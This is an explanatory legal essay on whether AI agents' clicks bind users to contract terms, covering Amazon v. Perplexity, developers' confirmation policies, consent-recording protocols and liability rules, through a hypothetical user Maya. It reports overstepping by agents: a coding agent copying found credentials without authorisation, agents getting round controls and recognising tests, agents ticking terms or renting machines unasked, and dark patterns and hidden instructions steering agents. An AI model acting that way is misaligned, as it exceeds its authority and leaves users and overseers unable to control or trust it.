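Amazon first tried to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, to keep an AI agent out of its store. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the case produced the first federal appellate ruling on how the statute applies to AI agents. The ruling is the nearest thing to a precedent on whose act an AI agent's click is, though it didn't concern contract formation.

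In 2025 Perplexity released a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant with a user-agent string, a short text that tells a website what software is visiting. Amazon could have used that string to block the Assistant.

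According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleged that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to avoid a block. In a letter on October 31, Amazon (2025) also complained that Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for example by not offering customers the option to add items to an existing delivery.

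Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. It called Perplexity's conduct a trespass, even if the intruder used "code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

To win under the relevant part of the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, first indicated that the question was close. On March 9, 2026, she granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Higher-court stays then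 kept the order on hold during the appeal.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting friends and caused messages to go out to those friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop, Power carried on, and the court held it liable. The law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the principle as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even when users have voluntarily shared their passwords. On that reading, Perplexity looked much like Power, because its users had agreed to the visits but the platform had forbidden them.

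### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the panel.

The result depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does. When the user asks the Assistant to find something, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the browser carries out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith took the clearest account of this from a brief by the digital-rights group EFF and several other organisations.

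Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide anything. Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper", and the Assistant's decisions came from Perplexity's servers, so Amazon argued that Perplexity was doing the shopping.

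The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith read "whoever" to mean a person. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so either the user or Perplexity must have accessed the computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system. The panel held that Perplexity did not enter by receiving pictures of pages and sending instructions, and that the user had entered with the Assistant's help.

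The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. Smith worried that Amazon's theory "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access. The law shouldn't leave people unsure whether asking a browser to find a cheaper product is a federal crime.

*Power Ventures* was the main obstacle. Smith distinguished it because the court in 2016 had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Nearly all of that court's analysis concerned authorization. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* draws a more factual distinction, that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. This distinction is more persuasive, because the earlier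 court's not discussing access is a weak reason to treat two similar companies differently. Either way, *Power Ventures* remains good law, so a developer that does access a platform's computers still needs the platform's permission.

The panel said less about California's statute, which also covers a person who *causes* a computer to be accessed. Perplexity arguably did so, because its servers directed the browser where to go. Smith accepted that the state's definition might be broader but held that it also concerned the person behind the access, who was the user.

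Amazon's evidence of harm didn't impress the panel either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, a harm Smith found rather abstract. The panel was also unsure how far users would hold the Assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it.

Smith limited the ruling to the technology as the parties had described it. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", the opinion reads. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one gaining entry. A footnote adds that Amazon may still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users".

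### Amazon turns to its terms

On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as FindLaw (2026) reports. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the panel's ruling stands and the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

Ten days later Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that using an AI agent there without permission broke Amazon's conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

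Amazon had few other options. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but the file addresses programs by name. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse had given no name for Amazon to list and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) was no longer available.

On September 21 Amazon also filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling rests on the panel's understanding of how Comet communicates with Amazon's store, so Amazon could reopen the CFAA claim if it can prove that understanding wrong. Constantin writes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law, not hacking law.

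Contract law gives Amazon a clear claim against its customers but a less clear one against developers. Meta and Perplexity aren't parties to a shopper's agreement with Amazon, and if it is the shopper who enters the store, the shopper also breaks its rules. Amazon could try to show that a developer had itself agreed to the Conditions of Use or had wrongfully induced customers to break them. The panel left claims like these open.

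In a comment on McCarthy's 2026 post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and helped them avoid being blocked. Ticketmaster won on several grounds. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might suggest that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Alternatively, the older case might show that Amazon can still beat Perplexity on other grounds. Goldman thinks courts may end up looking closely at how much a developer does for its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

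Goldman also warns that if every site can set its own conditions of entry through its terms, ordinary people may take on serious legal risks without knowing it. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and a business needs some power to keep unwanted visitors off its servers. So far, shoppers have mostly faced inconvenience, since Amazon has blocked the software and sued its developer.

Other companies allow AI agents. Wu mentions Shopify's "Agentic Storefronts", which let them find products and check out, and a common standard from OpenAI and Stripe for selling through agents. Amazon itself offers "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers.

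### What the ruling means for Maya's contract

The panel's reasoning helps Maya's platform somewhat. If a person who sends an agent into a store is the one who enters it, it is natural to conclude that the same person clicks the buttons. DeMott also views the agent as a tool, and that view now has an appellate court's support.

The opinion is of limited help with Maya's case because the panel had to choose between the user and the developer, and nobody asked whether the agent had done something the user didn't want. Choosing the user also left nobody liable, since Amazon hadn't sued any shoppers, whereas in Maya's case it means that she owes $420. The rule of lenity also weighed against holding Perplexity liable under a criminal statute, and contract law has no such rule. A judge could accept the whole opinion and still decide that Maya wasn't bound by the 12-month commitment.

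The shoppers in *Amazon v. Perplexity* also already had accounts, which is why Amazon's notice could refer to conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The Ninth Circuit's footnote makes the most sense for people like them, who accepted the terms themselves and later sent an agent. If the terms they accepted included a ban on agents, that ban is an ordinary promise. Maya's only acceptance came from the agent, so the footnote doesn't resolve whether she is bound by any terms.

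It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to agents that don't run on the user's computer. Wu points out that developers are moving agents from users' computers to their own. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. When such an agent visits a shop, the developer's machine, rather than the user's, contacts the shop's servers, so the main fact in Perplexity's favour is missing. Cooley advises developers that such agents carry more risk.

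Where the software runs should matter much less for contract formation. Maya gives the same instruction and gets the same account whether it runs on her laptop or in a data centre, and UNCITRAL's Model Law would attribute the click to her in either case. A court could therefore consistently find that the developer accessed the platform and that Maya contracted with the platform.

The agent's autonomy matters more than its location. The panel described a user who directs the Assistant to perform particular acts. If Maya asks an agent to sort her photos and it rents a server instead, it is much harder to say that she entered the hosting company's website with the agent's help. Smith's opinion leaves room for a different answer when an agent relies less on the user's direction.

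Wu proposes a test that could handle both problems. A court would ask whose purposes the software was serving rather than where it runs. A developer whose agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to share the user's right to access the platform. The developer would lose that protection if it used the access for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another project. Wu takes the idea from agency law, which limits delegated power to the purpose for which it was given.

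The test is hard for a platform to apply because it can't see the user's instruction. Wu replies that the platform can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence once a lawsuit begins. That may be adequate when Amazon is suing a developer, but it is unrealistic for a hosting company trying to collect a $420 bill. Wu also designed the test for anti-hacking law. It would put the photo-sorting case outside Maya's errand but wouldn't settle the 12-month plan, because the agent really was getting her hosting.

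Wu's account of the hacking cases supports treating a ban on agents as a promise. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company downloaded Oracle's materials for customers who were entitled to them, using automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that taking data by a forbidden method doesn't violate California's anti-hacking statute if taking the data is generally permitted. Wu likewise sees a platform's objection to a particular agent as a rule about how an authorized person enters. Maya was welcome to buy hosting, and the platform objected only to her method.

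### Could Congress decide who gets in?

Senator Mark Warner, who wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, has drafted an AI AGENT Act that covers agents' access to platforms. The draft dates from June 2026, before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and has no legal force. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes growing interest in such legislation at the federal and state levels.

The dispute with Amazon has produced arguments for and against a right of access. Wu objects to a rule that would let any platform expose a developer to federal liability simply by disapproving of its agent, particularly when large platforms send out agents of their own. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, but a delivery app is a separate business that sells the restaurant's meals, whereas a shopping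 agent may be using the customer's own account.

If Congress did require platforms to admit certain agents, a platform could no longer say that its offer excluded them, and a ban on automated sign-ups would probably be unenforceable against their users. Maya could still argue that she never authorised a full year. A registry might matter more for waiver, because a platform that could see it was dealing with a registered agent and still charged the card would find it hard to claim later that it had expected a human.

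## What do deployed agents do at a terms box, and what record do they leave?

In Maya's story, the agent ticked the box without asking her. Many agents are supposed to stop at that point under their developers' rules. Whether Maya's agent was supposed to stop affects what she could reasonably expect when she gave it the task. What either side can prove will depend largely on the records the agent left.

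### Do developers' rules make agents ask?

Google's rules are the most specific. Google offers developers a tool that lets its Gemini models operate a browser. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model proposes an action such as a click. The program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, repeating this process until the task is finished. A safety system can allow a proposed action, block it or require the user's confirmation.

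Under the built-in policies for Gemini 3 models, an agent shouldn't register accounts, accept terms of service or enter binding contracts on its own. The policies also block payments or require confirmation for them, and the user has to take over when a cookie banner appears. An agent that followed these policies would have had three reasons to stop during Maya's sign-up.

Developers can switch off some of the policies, although Google warns that the model may still ask for confirmation. Maya can't tell how an agent will behave at a terms box just from knowing which model it uses, because the company that built the product partly decides that behavior.

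Google also publishes sample instructions that developers can give the model. These describe the agent as "FORBIDDEN" from accepting terms of service on the user's behalf but require it to ask the user for confirmation, so the ban covers only accepting terms without asking. The same rule applies to tests meant to keep out robots, which would include a box labelled "I am a human". For purchases, the agent should fill in the whole form and ask just before the final click. Asking then would have helped Maya, because the finished order would have shown the 12-month period.

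When Anthropic released its first computer-using model in 2024, it similarly advised developers in its documentation to have a human confirm any task that needs affirmative consent, such as agreeing to terms of service. Its Chrome browser agent, which it began testing in 2025, asked before taking high-risk actions such as buying something or sharing personal data.

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the product's safety tests, describes a broader rule. OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user before finalizing actions that "affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an e-mail. Accepting a contract should count too, since it can create a debt, but the model has to infer that. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent also paused whenever the user stopped watching.

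According to OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, its newer models follow a company-wide policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each developer can adjust. A rule that an agent must ask for confirmation works only if somebody is there to answer. OpenAI lets users set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, so an agent could encounter new terms during a run that nobody is following.

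### How often do agents ask?

OpenAI has tested how often its agents ask for confirmation when they should:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

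The tests may have changed between 2025 and 2026, so small differences between the first row and the others mean little. OpenAI thought the 91% figure for ChatGPT agent was too low, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

The table has no separate score for accepting terms or opening accounts. If those actions resemble the general category, and if the scores carry over to real use, an agent that opened one account a week would open three or four a year without asking the user. It would almost always ask before paying. So users like Maya are more likely to have approved the price than the terms, and the evidence of their consent will probably be weakest for clauses such as arbitration and indemnity.

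A developer can't solve this by making its agent ask about everything. OpenAI tests its monitoring on behaviours that include asking for permission when the task is already clear and no policy requires it, which it treats as a way of avoiding work. The developer therefore has to decide whether its agent should ask at a terms box, and Maya could reasonably disagree with that decision.

Agents can also overstep without being deceived. In OpenAI's simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent inside the company, the model took seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI attributed such actions partly to the model reading instructions too permissively and assuming that anything not clearly prohibited was allowed. In one case, a user had asked the model to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't open its files, the model searched hidden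 folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation.

Maya's 12-month plan is a milder example of the same pattern. The agent went ahead, but she hadn't ruled out a long commitment. A court that applied agency law by analogy would still compare the agent with a careful human assistant, not with other language models.

Newer models seem to misbehave less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized transactions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that models can sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour in one doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

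Researchers outside the big developers have tested a related weakness, agents' susceptibility to dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices they didn't intend. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy et al., 2025) found that agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that dark patterns steered agents to the wrong outcome in more than 70% of its 700 web tasks, compared with 31% for people. Both studies used models that are now old, and they measured manipulation in general, not the acceptance of contract terms. They still give reason not to assume that an agent will protect its user from a pre-selected annual plan just because it processes every word on the page.

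### What does the user's "yes" cover?

If an agent shows Maya the completed order and a link to the terms, and she tells it to continue, she is in almost the same position as if she had clicked herself. She had a fair chance to look at the terms, so Patel's objection that she was never at the screen is much weaker.

But a confirmation can be much vaguer than that. In Google's sample response, the reason given for requiring confirmation is "Must check check-box". If Maya saw only those words, she would know that a box needed ticking but not that it referred to a contract. A court could still hold her to the terms, because she knew the agent was opening an account and could have asked what the box was for. It would be harder to conclude from her confirmation that she had agreed to an annual plan.

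The record of a confirmation can also be misleading. After the user agrees, the developer's program reports this to the model by setting a value called a safety acknowledgement to "true". Google's sample code has a placeholder where the developer should add the real question. The placeholder prints a message and then returns "CONTINUE" without any user input. If a developer left it in, the log would be full of acknowledgements that no human gave. A court would need evidence of how the product obtained each answer before relying on such a log.

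Suppose instead that the developer advertised that its agent always asks before accepting terms, but this time the agent didn't ask. Maya could argue that she had no reason to expect the agent to accept anything without her. This is a good answer to the delegation test and weakens any claim that she gave the agent implied authority to tick boxes. The agent's failure to ask would also support a claim against the developer for misleading advertising.

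The platform would reply that it knew nothing about the developer's promises and received an ordinary form. That reply is strongest if the law treats the agent purely as a tool, and weaker if rules on authority apply, because the platform's ignorance of the promises doesn't give the agent apparent authority.

### Signing up through Stripe

In Cloudflare and Stripe's scheme, the user gives much of their consent before the agent starts work. The user installs Stripe's software and logs in. The agent can then search a catalogue of services from different providers and choose among them, and Cloudflare notes that the user doesn't need to know what is in it. If the user's e-mail address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, the user gets a request to grant the agent access to that account, and no new one is created.

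InfoQ (2026) lists four steps that still need a human: logging in to Stripe for the first time, accepting the terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the project. If Maya had used this route, the platform would have had better evidence that she accepted its terms herself.

Stripe's (2026) terms for the scheme go much further. Users acknowledge that their agent is an "electronic agent" under UETA and that its transactions bind them. They accept responsibility as if they had acted themselves, even if they didn't authorise the transaction, the agent exceeded its authority, or the cause was a bug or a hallucination. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. PYMNTS reports that retailers like Target also treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

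The hosting company would have trouble suing Maya on these clauses, even if they covered her sign-up. Like her promises to the developer, they aren't promises to the host. Stripe's terms also exclude third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who can enforce a contract made for their benefit. It would be different if Maya and the host had agreed on a procedure for attributing the agent's acts to her, as the UN Model Law allows.

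The host could still use the clauses as evidence. Installing Stripe's software, linking a card and accepting such broad terms would be far stronger evidence of apparent authority than anything Maya did in the original story. A provider in the catalogue that knew about the clauses could claim to have relied on them, which would be a decent argument for holding Maya to an ordinary plan. But if the provider also knew of a limit on her spending, it couldn't reasonably ignore that limit.

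Another clause treats the user's "decision to provision" (set up) a service as acceptance of the provider's terms "as presented to you during the provisioning process". This wording is odd in a scheme where an agent may choose the service. If nobody showed Maya the terms, she could argue that the clause's condition wasn't met. Cloudflare avoids the problem by having a human accept its terms, and other providers would be wise to do the same.

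Stripe's terms also allow only business and professional use. Maya could use the service for her pottery shop but not for her holiday photos. Stripe may have included this limit partly to avoid consumer law, although that law can still apply to a customer who describes herself as a business.

### How the Legal Context Protocol works

A log from Maya's agent would show the terms it received, but the platform might have a different version on file. The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026, is meant to prevent disputes over such differences. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, runs it with the technology company Integra Ledger. The protocol's founding contributors include Google and IBM.

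The Legal Context Protocol relies on a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a document. Repeating the calculation on the same document gives the same code, but changing even one comma gives a different one. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the payment record includes the fingerprint of the terms, so either side can later prove which version applied.

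A fully documented purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website. The file contains a link to the terms and their fingerprint.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the file and the terms, calculates the fingerprint itself and checks that it matches.
3. The agent's software compares the deal with the buyer's policy, a list of what the agent may accept.
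4. If the seller requires explicit acceptance, the agent uses a digital key to sign the fingerprint, the main details of the deal and the time.
5. The seller checks the signature and issues a receipt with the same fingerprint. Both sides keep copies.

Many purchases would skip some of these steps. Under the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, the simplest version, the seller publishes only a link, and going ahead with the purchase counts as consent. This is closer to browsewrap than to clickwrap, though the draft compares it to both, because nobody clicks on anything that refers to the terms. US courts consistently decline to enforce browsewrap. Software can easily find a file at a standard address, but Maya is no more likely to see it than a link at the bottom of a page.

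### When does it stop for a person?

PYMNTS describes the protocol as halting high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, while the American Arbitration Association says it is "not a checkpoint in the transaction" and doesn't slow or block deals. Both are partly right, because the protocol itself records the terms and any stop comes from the policy the buyer sets for its own agent.

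That policy can limit the price, the length of the contract, the countries whose law may apply and the kinds of dispute resolution that the agent may accept. The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* suggests that a person should be involved in the following cases:

- a commitment above a set amount
- the first purchase from a seller
- terms under the law of a new country
- a clause that sends disputes to a body the buyer hasn't used before
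- anything the agent marks as unusual

In an example from the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a company's agent is about to commit the company to spending $25,000 a year on a software service, but the policy lets the agent sign only for amounts below $10,000. The process stops, and the agent signs only after an employee has reviewed the terms, the amount and the dispute clauses and given approval.

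Maya's $420 would fall far below that amount. But a rule for new sellers would have stopped her agent, and so would a one-month limit on contracts. These are only suggestions, and a buyer who wants to shop faster can leave them out. The approval may also come from a "supervisor agent" with greater authority. If the supervisor is software, the record will show that somebody's system approved the deal, but not that a person did.

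The policy check is also limited to separate data fields, such as the amount and the place for resolving disputes. The software ignores the ordinary text of the terms because sellers could hide instructions to the agent there. This is a sensible precaution, but the agent could pass every check and still accept an indemnity or automatic renewal clause that appears only in the text. The parties could then prove exactly which clause was in the document, even though neither Maya nor her policy had considered it.

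The American Arbitration Association also has an interest in the outcome, because more arbitration clauses could mean more business for it. The protocol lets sellers name a method of arbitration, and the worked example uses the association's own rules. This is a reason to be careful about the draft's legal claims, especially those that favour treating a purchase as consent, but it doesn't make the fingerprint any less reliable.

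### Mandates and approvals

The Legal Context Protocol mainly documents the seller's terms. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, focuses more on what the buyer has permitted an AI agent to do, which it documents in digitally signed records called mandates.

If the user is present, the agent puts together a cart and the seller signs it, committing to the items and the price. The user then signs the same cart, which produces a cart mandate. If the user won't be present, they sign an intent mandate in advance. The intent mandate describes what the agent may buy and can set conditions, such as which sellers it may use or an expiry date. The agent can buy when it finds a match. A separate payment mandate records, for the card network and the bank, that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

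A cart mandate would have been much better evidence against Maya than her agent's click. If the cart had listed 12 months at $35, her signature would have covered the $420, and she could hardly have denied approving the full year. An intent mandate for "hosting at up to $40 a month" would have left the same doubt as her original prompt, but the platform could at least have proved what she asked for. The platform would also have known about her limit if the mandate had included the words "month to month only".

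Even a signed cart may not cover the rest of the contract. According to a comparison by the Legal Context Protocol, payment mandates cover authorisation, spending limits and the scope of the delegation, but not the seller's terms. The comparison comes from a project intended to fill that gap, but it is consistent with the design of mandates, which can list an item and a price without mentioning arbitration.

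The EU's digital identity wallet could provide a similar record with official backing. Rida gives the example of an attestation that one party may buy up to €100 of goods for another. The attestation could also state how long the authority lasts, and the seller could check it online. This would resolve the main difficulty with apparent authority, because the platform would have the user's own statement of the limits. It would help only where the wallet is in use and sellers accept it, and the rollout is gradual.

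*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an internet standard proposed in August, would record something narrower: a person's approval of one exact action. The person has to pass an identity check on their device before signing, and others can verify the receipt without relying on the agent or the company that runs it. That would avoid the weakness of a log in which a program merely reports that a user said yes.

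MyTerms, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, reverses the usual arrangement. The individual, or software acting for them, proposes privacy terms to a website by pointing to one of several standard agreements published by an independent organisation. The website accepts or declines, and both sides keep a matching record. Maya would know what the agreement contained because she had chosen it. But the standard covers only the use of personal data, so the platform would still set the price, the 12 months and the arbitration clause.

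### What would each record prove?

Suppose Maya's dispute reached a court and every one of these records existed:

| Record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | What Maya asked for, what the page looked like and what the agent did | Whether the log is complete, and whether Maya saw any of it |
| Stripe's confirmation of identity | Whose Stripe account the agent was using | Whether that person wanted this plan |
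| Fingerprint of the terms | Which version the platform offered | Whether anybody accepted it |
| Signed acceptance under the Legal Context Protocol | That a particular key signed those terms at a particular time | Whether the agent had authority to use the key for this deal |
| Payment mandate | Who delegated the purchase and within what limits | Whether the seller's other terms are in the contract |
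| Receipt for one approved action | That a person approved exactly that action | Whether the person read or understood the terms |

The agent's log is the most useful record for questions about notice. Google advises developers to keep prompts, screenshots, the model's proposed actions, the safety system's responses and the actions the program carried out. A court could use the screenshots to apply the screen test to the page as it looked that day, and the prompt to compare the 12-month plan with what Maya had asked for.

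Gemini also attaches a short explanation to each action, for example that it is clicking a box to accept the terms. This is better evidence than an explanation requested months later, but it is still text the model generated and doesn't prove why the model acted as it did.

The developer or the user usually keeps the log, so the platform may see it only after a lawsuit begins. Whoever keeps the log could have changed it. The fingerprint and the digital signatures help because each side can check them without trusting the other's files.

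Some claims about digital signatures are too strong. Under the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3*, a digital signature on a fingerprinted document "cannot be repudiated", because the signer either produced it or didn't. This is roughly right about whether a particular key was used. But if Maya's agent used the key for a deal she hadn't authorised, she could accept that the key was used and still deny that the signature was her act, a dispute that can't be settled mathematically.

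The project's own legal guidance, *Appendix E* of the Legal Context Protocol, is more careful. It acknowledges that a signature doesn't resolve every question of authority and that no binding ruling decides whether an agent's purchase at the simplest level binds its principal. It treats a signature that complies with the buyer's policy as within the agent's actual authority. This seems right if the policy expresses what the buyer wanted, but less convincing if it was a default that the developer supplied and Maya never opened.

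A policy may also protect Maya less than she expects, because buyers normally keep their policies private. If her policy limited contracts to one month and the agent ignored it, the record would show that the agent lacked actual authority. It wouldn't show that the platform knew this, and a private limit didn't help the record company in *Kidd*. The protocol lets buyers disclose part of their policy to the other side. A buyer worried about long commitments should disclose that limit, although the seller may then also learn how much the buyer is willing to spend.

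None of these records would prove that anyone understood the terms. *Appendix E* relies on the integrity of the record instead of trying to show that the agent understood them. For most purposes, this puts Maya in the same position as a human customer who hasn't read the terms. But if the platform argues that she ratified the deal or knowingly broke the ban on automated sign-ups, a receipt she opened and a copy of the terms she downloaded would be stronger evidence than her agent's signature.

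## What does each answer mean for supervising agents that acquire resources?

An AI agent needs resources to do much beyond producing text, and most of them come with terms. According to Cloudflare, a coding agent needs an account, a way to pay and an access key before it can put software online. Rented machines, payment services and paid data usually require a similar sign-up. The acceptance of terms is therefore a natural point at which to limit what agents obtain, or at least to find out who is responsible for the agents.

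Accepting the terms may also be the last checkpoint for some time. Maya's agent ticked one box and received an access key. Suppose she later asks it to make her website load faster, and it uses the key to rent ten machines from the same company at $2 an hour each, without accepting any new terms. They run for 30 days before she notices, and the bill is $14,400. Hosting terms commonly make the customer pay for all use of the account's keys, so whether Maya owes the money depends largely on whether the first click bound her.

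A spending cap would have helped. The ten machines would have reached Stripe's default limit of $100 a month in five hours. But the limit applies to each provider separately, so an agent that spread its purchases over 20 providers could still spend $2,000 a month. Cloudflare suggests that users who raise the limit set budget alerts, though these still require someone to read them.

### Four rules for one bill

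A court or legislature could apply any of four rules to Maya's bill. A strict rule would hold her to every acceptance by her agent. The tool view and the UN Model Law come close to this. An authority rule, borrowed from agency law, would hold her only to what she authorised or led the platform to believe she had authorised. A review rule like Uganda's would hold her to the terms only if a person could have read them beforehand. Under an invalidity rule, software couldn't accept terms at all. The usual argument for invalidity is that no human reviewed the deal. UETA and the UN texts reject that argument, but a platform can still insist that a human accept.

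| Rule | Who pays the $14,400? | Who has reason to watch the agent? | What would platforms demand at sign-up? | How does the rule fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Maya | Maya, and the platform if she may be unable to pay | A name and a working card | Maya has no money, doesn't know what is happening or can't be found |
| Authority | The platform, unless Maya authorised the rental or seemed to | Both | Evidence of what the agent may buy | Vague instructions cause disputes, and standard terms can override the rule |
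| Review | Maya, if the terms and prices were public | Nobody in particular | Nothing beyond a readable page of terms | People could have read the terms but didn't |
| Invalidity | Mostly the platform | The platform | A human's acceptance | The platform's usage rules disappear along with the debt |

### Liability without money or knowledge

The strict rule works well when the principal has money and is paying attention. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl) describes a chief executive who used AI tools to set up an online shop, write its advertisements and deal with its customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. Bearing the cost gave him a reason to supervise the software, and he knew enough to do so.

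Maya knows much less. Her ten machines cost $480 a day. She loses about that much if she reads an alert on the first evening, but she may owe $3,360 if she checks her account only once a week. Strict liability gives her a reason to check more often only if she suspects that her agent can rent machines, so a bigger penalty wouldn't change her behaviour while she thinks she has a $35 hosting plan.

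Her means also limit what the rule can do. If a creditor could collect at most $3,000 from her, a bill of $14,400 or even $144,000 would cost her no more than a bill of $3,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. She has little financial reason to pay for precautions against losses that would fall on somebody else.

In this case the platform would bear the $11,400 shortfall. A sensible hosting company can anticipate this, and might let a new customer rent one machine but ask for a deposit before the tenth. So even a strict rule leaves much of the supervision of large purchases to the platform.

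The developer could probably prevent the problem most easily, because it decides whether the agent stops for approval before spending money. But the strict rule affects the developer only indirectly, because the developer's terms shift the loss back to users. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to add an approval step only if users care how safely an agent spends when they choose one.

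### Authority and the cost of checking

The bill is 360 times the monthly budget Maya originally gave her agent. A careful human assistant would not have taken "make my site load faster" as permission to spend that much, so under the authority rule the platform would have trouble showing that she authorised the rental itself.

The platform could instead argue that if Maya authorised the agent to accept the terms, and they make the customer pay for all use of the account, it needs no separate authority for the ten machines. A court should be slow to accept this. Oklahoma's highest court held that a roofer's authority to choose shingles did not include authority to accept arbitration, and a promise to pay without limit is a much larger addition to a $40 errand than arbitration was to choosing shingles.

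A platform that expected to lose that argument would want evidence of authority before letting an agent spend much. It could ask for a mandate that states a spending limit, or e-mail the account holder when an order is very different from earlier ones. Checking every $35 sign-up this way might cost more than it saved, but an e-mail is worth sending when $14,400 is at stake.

For large or unusual purchases, the authority rule seems the best of the four because it uses what each side knows. Maya knows what she asked for, and the platform can see that an account that used to serve photographs of pottery has started ten machines. If she can pay, the platform has little reason to tell her about the machines under the strict rule, but the authority rule gives it one.

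Platforms can contract around the authority rule, though. Stripe's terms already make users responsible for transactions in which an agent exceeds its authority. If a human accepted a clause like that at the start of every sign-up, the authority rule would in practice become a strict rule, except where consumer law prevented it.

Users could abuse it too. A user could give an agent narrow written instructions, then keep whatever the extra machines produced if it was valuable and disown the rental if it wasn't. The law on ratification limits this, but the platform would have to prove what the user knew.

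### Terms that somebody could have read

The review rule does much less to encourage supervision. If the platform's terms and hourly prices were on a public page, a person could have read them, so Maya owes the $14,400. The rule gives nobody more reason to watch the agent, because it concerns the terms and not the purchase.

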